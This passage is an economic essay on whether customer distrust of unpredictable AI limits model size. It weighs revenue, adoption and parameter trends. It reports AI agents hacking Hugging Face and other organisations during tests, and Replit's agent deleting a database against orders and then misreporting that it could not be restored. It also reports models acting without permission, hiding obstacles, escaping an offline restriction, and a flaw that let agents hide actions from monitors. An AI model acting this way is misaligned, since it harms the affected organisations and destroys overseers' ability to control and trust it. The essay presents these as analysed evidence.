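Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity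 tests*).

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the recent security incidents are an example of what autonomy can lead to, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects the consequences of such behaviour to worsen as models gain autonomy.

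American firms kept adopting AI after July. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, put the Census share at about 22% in July. The share had risen by about 0.6 points a month since November, and it rose by roughly 1 point a month from July to early October. Sampling error could explain the faster rise, but the figures show no sign of a decline. The 40.7% average for large firms covers 13 July to 4 October, almost exactly the period after the Hugging Face attack.

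Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners between 10 and 24 August, soon after the news broke. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, up from 77% in 2025. The share of users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42%, while the share who used it to write marketing copy fell from 74% to 65%. Owners were thus giving AI some weightier work. But The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% of the users had agents, so most had no AI that could act by itself as the OpenAI agents had. People who join a bank's training programme may also be keener on new tools than other owners.

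Sales are harder to interpret because Anthropic's slowdown seems to have begun at about the time of its disclosure. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that the company's run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July. If July's sales were a twelfth of that, or $5.4 billion, they were 41% above the monthly average for the second quarter. August and September would then have averaged $5.8 billion, only about 7% above July. July's sales may have been lower, in which case sales grew more in the later months and the slowdown was less sharp.

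By contrast, OpenAI's monthly revenue rose by about 25% from August to September on the figures above, even though far more of its agents had taken part in an intrusion. Friar said that OpenAI's business with firms doubled during the quarter. If buyers had acted mainly out of fear of unpredictable agents, OpenAI's sales should have suffered at least as much as Anthropic's.

Other explanations fit the difference between the two companies better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that people disliked several of Anthropic's models, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and that Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data discouraged some from using its model Fable. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts also reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead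 of 47%, so they explain only a little of the slowdown.

Anthropic also paid high prices for short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, and gave this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. It would have needed less capacity if customers had been leaving in large numbers, although it may have used some of it for research.

### Why the summer is a weak test

The agents in these incidents were taking tests rather than doing work for customers. The airline could reasonably conclude from them that an agent with wide internet access may do things nobody asked for, but it could not learn how often its own agent refuses a valid refund. The incidents are better evidence of how buyers react to alarming news than of how they react to errors in a product they use.

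Contracts also delay any reaction. Suppose a firm's customers all sign one-year contracts, with renewals spread evenly through the year. Only a sixth of the contracts would have come up for renewal in August and September. If a tenth of those customers left, revenue would fall by less than 2%. Customers who pay by usage can cut back the same day, so a large and immediate loss of confidence should still have been visible in the third quarter, but a slow one might not appear until 2027.

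New products came out in the same weeks. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, and it was also cutting prices. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of the intrusions from that of the launch. A researcher would need something like spending data from before and after July for two similar groups of customers, one that had given agents access to live systems and one that used only chatbots.

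The published figures rule out a mass departure, but they cannot rule out a sizeable loss. For example, if Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 60% in a calmer quarter, it lost about $1.5 billion, or 8% of what it would otherwise have earned.

### The stall at OpenAI

OpenAI's growth stopped in the autumn. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that its run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. They blamed the stall largely on GPT-6.2, a new model that disappointed many users. The Journal's report does not mention the July intrusions.

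GPT-6.2 cannot explain the whole stall unless sales rose in October and then fell back. It came out at least halfway through the two months, because thezvi was still waiting for it when he wrote about the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. OpenAI had also withheld a planned October release over safety concerns, so the incidents may have hurt its revenue by leaving it with less to sell. Lower prices could also have played a part. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI introduced a model for high-volume office tasks at half the price of two of its other models.

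Buyers had good alternatives in those weeks. Forlini quotes a tester who "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Google's new Neon model was gaining users, and Amazon had just released an open model called Ergo. When customers switch from one leading developer to another, the first loses revenue, but demand for large models doesn't fall. The accounts of the stall contain no evidence that customers chose smaller models because they were easier to predict.

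### When a failure reached the customer

Failures in products are better evidence than failures in tests because the people affected can stop using the product. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes programs from users' descriptions. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it not to change anything. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

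Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced changes within days. The company separated development databases from those used by live applications, and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Lemkin kept using Replit. In September 2025, the company said that its annualised revenue had reached $150 million, up from $2.8 million less than a year before. Much of that growth came before the deletion, and the total does not show how many customers left because of it. Still, the company restricted what the agent could reach, as many of the firms that Pan and colleagues interviewed had done, and did not need a smaller or simpler model to keep growing.

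A month later, OpenAI upset many more people when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and at the same time removed GPT-4o, a model they liked, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said their routines no longer worked. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give paying users GPT-4o back.

Customers who asked for the older model when they had a newer and more capable one were objecting to the change of manner and the lack of warning, so their protest is not good evidence of a ceiling. They could not have been choosing by size, because OpenAI did not publish either model's size. The protest also faded. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and 800 million in October. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying users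 could choose it, so the share among them was higher, perhaps around 1%.

The episode shows that customers value stable behaviour. A developer can preserve it by keeping old versions available, but then has to pay to run several models at once.

Customers can lose a model for reasons unrelated to how it behaves. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that similar interruptions could happen again. Firms that relied on Fable had a strong reason to keep a second supplier. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter, so most customers evidently came back or moved to another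 of its models.

The same prospectus describes the clearest case of a large customer leaving. In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The July intrusions cannot have caused the order, which came five months earlier.

### Retention and abandoned projects

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), this means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends $900, even counting those who cut back or left. If customers often gave up on AI after meeting its errors, their spending should have shrunk.

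Average retention can be this high even when many customers leave. Suppose ten customers each spent $100 last year. If five leave and the other five raise their spending to $1,800 each, the total is $9,000 and retention is 900%, the same as if all ten had stayed and spent $900 each. The retention figure also compares spending with a year earlier, so most of the growth it records probably came before July.

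There is slightly more recent evidence that existing customers widened their use. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than half of the customers who bring Anthropic at least $100,000 a year used both its platform for building software and at least one of its own applications between July and September 2026, up from about 30% in the last quarter of 2025. The number of customers of that size grew from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September.

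For ChatGPT, the nearest measure is the number of subscribers. OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that about 100 million people paid for it, or 8.5% of weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users. PYMNTS describes this as a slight rise since the second quarter. The total can stay stable even if many subscribers leave, as long as new ones replace them. If 5% left each month, OpenAI would need 5 million new subscribers a month to keep the total at 100 million.

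PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many small firms try AI and then drop it. In its survey, 88% of firms had used AI at some point, but 26% of all firms now used it rarely or never. Subtracting the 12% that had never tried it leaves 14%, or about one in six of those that had. Some of these may have had little use for AI from the start. In the same survey, 23% said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work, and 14% said they were paid to repair AI output.

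Firms abandon AI projects much more often than they abandon AI. In a 2025 survey of firms in North America and Europe by the research company S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% said they had scrapped most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The most quoted number about agents is a prediction the consultancy Gartner made in June 2025, that firms would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Only poor control of risks has much to do with unpredictability, and Gartner did not say how many cancellations it would cause.

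Cancellations and use can rise together, because firms that try many projects will drop many. For example, if a firm started four projects in 2024 and dropped one, it kept three. If it then started twenty in 2025 and dropped ten, its failure rate doubled from 25% to 50%, but it kept ten more projects.

Before the July intrusions, cost was already the main complaint among firms reconsidering their AI spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described American companies as shocked by their AI bills, and Altman called concern over cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Anthropic warned investors that customers might spend less or switch to cheaper or open models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue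 growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Switching to save money is not evidence that customers have reached a limit on how usable the models are.

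## Whether models have stopped growing, and why

According to the ceiling argument, developers eventually stop enlarging their models. Several apparently did stop for a while after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and some of the best models of 2024 were probably much smaller than GPT-4. Training compute kept rising in those years, so parameter counts and compute need to be tracked separately. If customers' distrust led developers to make smaller models, there should also be evidence of it in prices, in buyers' choices and in the reasons developers gave.

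### Parameters

Most figures for the size of closed models are estimates. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) inferred the size of GPT-4o from its speed and price. A chip has to process every active parameter for each token it produces, so smaller models are usually faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens a second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as GPT-4, but said he could be wrong by a factor of two.

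| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all | Developer |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | not published | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 200 billion | not published | Speed and price |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 400 billion | not published | Speed and price |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | all | Developer |
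| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | not published | Elon Musk |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Developer |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 685 billion | 37 billion | Developer |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 to 29 trillion | not published | Factual recall |
| Grok 4.5 | by July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | not published | Elon Musk |

The estimate for GPT-5.5 uses a method from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) that infers a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. Earlier research suggests that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. A university's founding year takes about 9 bits, because it could be any of some 500 years. At 2 bits per parameter, storing it takes four or five parameters. Li tested 93 open models of known size on factual questions, measured how their scores rose with size, and used that relationship to estimate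 the size of closed models.

The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, according to a table on Thompson's website LifeArchitect. Even the low end is well above the estimate for GPT-4. But 9.7 trillion is six times the size of the largest open model Li checked the method against, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. Li now gives broad bands instead of single figures.

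xAI's sizes went down and may go up again. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, reports that Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Grok 4, and that Musk announced a successor with 2 trillion. Musk has also promised a 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* expected early in the year. By August 2026 the company had not released it and was aiming for the end of the year, according to Anna (2026), in *What Is Grok 5?*.

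Open models have grown in total size but shrunk in active size, the number of parameters used for each token. Llama 3.1 used all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while Kimi K2 has more than twice as many but uses only 32 billion. Which measure of size is more useful depends on the question. Li found that total parameters are a better predictor than active parameters of how many facts a model has learned, while the computation needed for each token depends mostly on active parameters.

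In 2024, Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their models' sizes, so outsiders cannot confirm whether the forecast was right.

### Training compute

The largest training runs kept growing, but for a time the best models did not come from them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that compute for the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a model released two and a half years after GPT-4 would have used 56 times as much compute as GPT-4. Most of the best models of that period used less than three times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

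GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an exception. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used 35% of that capacity, the run took between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, Epoch AI gives a speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. On these estimates, GPT-4.5 would have used roughly two to eight times as much compute as GPT-5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

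Epoch AI counts only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 as a whole, because its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Other developers did not follow OpenAI in reducing training compute. Grok 3, released in the same month as GPT-4.5, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. Based on past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. It also predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the compute figure needed to confirm this.

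### Why developers made smaller models

Erdil's first explanation is that AI companies had too many customers. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and producing an answer takes about 2. A developer can often get the same performance from a smaller model by training it on more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. Researchers call this overtraining. The figures below are invented, and compute is in units of 10²⁵ operations.

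| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Compute to train | 6 | 9 |
| Compute to serve 10 trillion tokens | 2 | 1 |
| Compute to serve 100 trillion tokens | 20 | 10 |

The smaller model takes 50% more compute to train but half as much to run, so it needs less compute overall once customers use more than 30 trillion tokens. At 100 trillion, the total is 26 for the larger model and 19 for the smaller one. If customers had used only 10 trillion, the larger model would have needed less, at 8 against 10. On this account, weak demand would have favoured larger models, the reverse of what the ceiling argument predicts.

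Developers had also corrected a mistake in their theory. A 2020 formula implied that they should spend extra compute mainly on adding parameters. In 2022, Google's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and much more training text, beat far larger models. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) calculates that a trillion-parameter model would have cost about $25 million to train under the old formula and $650 million under the corrected one. Erdil points out that a correction like this happens only once, so it cannot keep shrinking models.

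Reasoning models made speed more valuable. Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer. The user waits 60 seconds at GPT-4 Turbo's 55 tokens a second and 26 seconds at 125, the middle of GPT-4o's range. Without the reasoning, the waits would be about 5 and 2 seconds, and few users would care about the difference.

The training behind these reasoning models also provided some of the benefit of scale. Epoch AI estimates that it let developers cut the compute for learning to predict text roughly tenfold without losing performance. Developers tried the new training on smaller models first, because experiments on large ones take longer and cost more. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's coding models, and Epoch AI thinks it had no time to apply the new methods at the scale of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last, because developers were increasing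 this kind of training about tenfold every four months and would soon be spending as much on it as on everything else.

A shortage of training text probably contributed less to the shrinkage, since overtraining uses more text. Synthetic data, which is text that models write for training other models, did favour smaller models, because it let developers use extra compute to produce better text instead of adding parameters. Some companies also trained small models to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably made this way. If so, their developers still had a use for larger models that customers never saw.

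Neither Erdil nor Epoch AI mentions customers who found larger models too hard to predict or understand. Both worked from outside the companies, so such customers may still have existed. But cost, speed and better training are enough to explain why models shrank, and each also explains something that distrust does not, such as why developers used more compute to train smaller models.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor described downward pressure on model size, which they too attributed mainly to cost. The pressure was real, but it did not stop developers from building very large models. xAI released a 3-trillion-parameter model within a year, and open models passed a trillion parameters soon afterwards.

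Part of the reason may be that skills are easier than facts to compress into fewer parameters. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could do it, according to Scientific American. But Li found that newer open models did no better on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Customers who need rare facts therefore have a reason to want larger models, unless the model can look the facts up.

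### The withdrawal of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 comes closest to being a very large model that the market rejected. The technical notes *GPT 4.5* list its price as $150 per million output tokens, which was 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April 2025, less than two months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. It said the new GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with less delay.

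Disappointing capability mattered too. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Coding was the work developers were most willing to pay for.

GPT-4.5 was more reliable on factual questions than the smaller GPT-4o. OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-4.5 got 62.5% of SimpleQA questions right and 37.1% wrong, while GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 61.8% wrong. At an equal price, a customer worried about invented facts should have preferred the larger model. But GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much, and for most uses the extra accuracy was evidently not worth the difference.

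### What buyers choose

Early download counts seem to favour the ceiling argument. Lohn found that the two most popular language models on Hugging Face in July 2023 had only 110 million and 561 million parameters, and that each was downloaded over 40 million times a month. People downloaded the smallest version of Llama, with 7 billion parameters, 25 times as often as the version with 65 billion.

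Lohn suggests that the small version was good enough for many narrow jobs and could run on a single chip, while the large one usually needed several. Download counts also leave out people who used GPT-4 or another closed model, who were the customers that most wanted capability.

*State of AI* (2025), however, found that small open models were losing share of use to medium and large ones, even though developers kept releasing new small models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic. They counted models with fewer than 15 billion parameters as small and those with more than 70 billion as large.

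OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers and enthusiasts, and its records miss small models that people run on their own machines. Large open models had also become cheaper to use as their active size fell, so the study does not show what people would choose at equal prices. But it gives no sign that people were abandoning large models because they found them unpredictable.

Price lists show what developers expect buyers to pay for the strongest model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists their prices as $40 and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI had just cut Astra's price by 20%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Astra's price therefore fell from five times Sol's to four times.

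For some work, that premium buys very little. On one coding test, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Suppose a job costs $1 with Sol and $5 with Astra, and half a point means Astra succeeds at five more jobs in every 1,000. The customer would pay $4,000 extra for those five successes, or $800 each. Many customers would choose Sol on those terms, however much they trusted Astra. OpenAI says many of its employees use Sol by default.

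OpenAI does not publish how much of each model it sells, or whether Astra has more parameters than Sol. Pan and colleagues' interviews are better evidence of what buyers want when cost matters little. The teams they interviewed mostly chose powerful models.

### A model that OpenAI held back

Developers provide better evidence of a limit than customers do. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, which The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify.

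This is the kind of unpredictability the ceiling argument depends on, because a user could not foresee what the model would do or rely on its report afterwards. It also came with an improvement, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

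The airline's agent could face the same trade-off. If the payment system rejects a valid refund, an agent that gives up leaves the customer to complain, while a more persistent one looks for another way and may use a manager's login. Training that rewards finished refunds encourages persistence, but it also encourages misusing the login unless the developer can detect and penalise it.

Gans's model assumes that a better AI model is never worse at any task. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, and the added loss was apparently large enough that OpenAI chose not to sell it. But OpenAI has not linked the problem to size. It has not disclosed whether GPT-6.1 Astra was larger than GPT-6 Astra, and a developer could make a model more persistent by changing only its training.

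OpenAI did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. A supporter of the ceiling argument could say this is what they would expect, since OpenAI sold the cheaper model and withheld the stronger one. But the gap lasted only seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out. OpenAI says it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

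The problem persisted, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI found the new model about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra overall, but more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about. OpenAI therefore seems to have released the model because it was no worse overall than the last one, not because it had become predictable.

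### Dangerous abilities

Developers have restricted other models because of what they can do, which is a different problem from unpredictability. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in secure systems without human help. The company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic had earlier limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for a similar reason.

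A model that hacked only when told to, and always succeeded, would be perfectly predictable but still dangerous in a criminal's hands. A developer that restricts this ability loses sales to people who want it, so the restriction does not indicate weak demand. Restrictions can still make the largest models less profitable, because the developer pays the full cost of training but sells only part of what the model can do.

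The two problems overlap when a capable model acts without permission. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to attack software suppliers without authorisation in simulations. An agent that can break into other companies' systems can do far more harm by acting without permission than one that can only send a wrong refund, so the expected harm can be higher even if it does so less often.

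### The September pause and its aftermath

OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a research model got around a restriction during training on 20 September 2026. The model was supposed to work offline but reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI's pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is 7% to 12% of the training time Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5. A single pause of this length would therefore not delay a new model much, but longer or more frequent pauses could.

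Containing such models may become more expensive as they improve. Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, separately reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

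In these episodes OpenAI acted before customers could refuse anything. This gives the fourth step of the ceiling argument some support that doesn't depend on the second and third, because a developer may hold back a model to avoid accidents, lawsuits or regulation even when customers would buy it. So far this has led to delays and restricted access, but developers have continued to prepare for larger training runs.

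Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much of that computing power will go to serving customers rather than training, so the growth does not guarantee larger models. But companies would have less reason to buy so many chips if they expected demand to stop growing.

A shortage of chips could slow growth in the next few years. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers do not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so their compute can still grow faster than the total supply if they take a larger share. Once they have most of it, their training runs can grow only as fast as the industry builds chips and data centres, and spending on these is already approaching $1 trillion a year.
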